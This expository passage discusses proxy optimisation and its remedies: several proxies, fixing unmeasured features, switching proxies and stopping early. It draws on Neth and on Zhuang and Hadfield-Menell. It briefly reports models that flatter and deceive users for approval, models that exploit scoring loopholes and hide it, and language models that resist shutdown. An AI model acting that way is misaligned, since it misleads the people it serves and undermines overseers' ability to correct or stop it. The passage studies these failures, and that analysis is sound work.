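They did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the trends they measured might break down for models that could. Later models have exploited flaws in proxies in more worrying ways. Neth cites Williams and colleagues (2025) on manipulation and deception by models optimised for users' approval, and Chen and colleagues (2025) for evidence that models exploit loopholes in the scoring of coding and other problems and conceal this. Users like flattery, and honesty is harder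 to score, so the failure resembles that of the recommendation site, which gave up well-being for revenue. These results don't show that honesty falls to its lowest possible level, as it would under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption of complete optimisation.

A proxy can also fail because it counts something it should leave out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a system that gets a large reward for reaching a goal but then spends a long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means to the goal. If the goal is worth 100 and the system has to wait about 1,000 steps for another chance at it, reaching the goal as often as possible earns about 0.1 per step.

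If the proxy also gives the system 5 for every step it spends in the intermediate state, the system does best by staying there and never reaching the goal. Developers can easily make this mistake because the intermediate state does have a high value in the reinforcement learning sense of expected future reward. A developer who adds that value to the reward is rewarding a means as if it were an end.

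### Several proxies

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. How much people can reduce it depends on its cause.

Using several measures works well against random error. If the university averages two tests with independent errors, the average quality of the top 1 per cent rises from 1.88 to 2.18, and with four tests it rises to 2.38. Machine learning researchers similarly require a language model to do well according to several reward models. Coste and colleagues (2023), whom Neth cites, found that this reduces overoptimisation.

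But several proxies can all leave out the same thing. If the recommendation site measures revenue in three different ways, its revenue figures will be more accurate, but the site will still sacrifice users' well-being. Even a noisy survey of well-being would help more than a better measure of revenue.

People also can't avoid choosing a proxy by requiring only that a system's preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory. Neth argues that a system could satisfy all these axioms and still kill everyone, because they don't require its utility function to resemble ours.

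### Leaving other things alone

Another remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything that the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, a system that has to keep beauty at 3 can raise happiness only until the spare resources run out, which leaves the world with a value of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. A world that starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 reaches a value of 6 and stays there. With beauty fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value, so neither world can end up worse than it began.

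Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for their model in general but acknowledge that it would be hard in practice. The system would have to leave a long list of things unchanged, including some that nobody has identified.

### Changing the proxy

People can also replace the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as how much a slight increase in that feature raises the true value, relative to the resources used. For the recommendation site, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/2 for revenue and engagement but 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so revenue plus engagement is a good proxy. When all four levels reach 5, all the sensitivities are 1/10, and the designers should stop optimising.

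This strategy requires a system that doesn't waste resources. A wasteful one might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, if the designers must prepare for this worst case, their best option is to switch the system off at once. The strategy also requires the system to change things slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

In a version with stronger guarantees, the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the system changes nothing else. The site could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, and then trade well-being for engagement until both are at 5. This raises its value from 16 to 20, the highest it can reach.

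Neth objects that the designers would need to measure every feature and know how much it contributes to the true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. This objection is strong against the mathematical guarantee but weaker against changing proxies in general, because a school may be unable to measure education precisely and still notice that its pupils have stopped reading for pleasure.

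Neth also uses this point to defend sceptics who reject a test of machine intelligence after an AI system passes it. The system's success can reveal that the test was a poor proxy for intelligence, so the sceptics are not necessarily moving the goalposts, as critics often claim. The defence is most convincing when the sceptics can say what the test missed.

### Stopping early

The least demanding remedy is to optimise the proxy until things start getting worse and then stop. Karwowski and colleagues (2024), whom Neth cites, suggest something similar for reinforcement learning. In Neth's example, a system that starts at (3, 3) and uses its spare resources first would stop at a value of 6.58. Stopping there requires knowing that the value has begun to fall, but not knowing the figure itself.

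It can be hard to know whether maximising a proxy is doing harm. A site's users may become lonelier over several years, long after its designers have changed the recommendations. Other events can also hide the effect. If a flood makes a town's residents unhappy, the council might abandon a programme that was helping them, and in a good year it might continue one that was harming them. A comparison with similar towns could help separate the causes. Even when officials notice the harm, the law or their own institution may require them to continue.

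With AI systems, stopping early also depends on being able to switch the system off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it isn't clear how much of this is role-play.

When people manipulate a measure for their own benefit, another option is to hide exactly how it works. A law school can't tailor its admissions to a ranking formula it has never seen. But secrecy also makes it easier for the people who produce the ranking to favour their friends without anyone else finding out.
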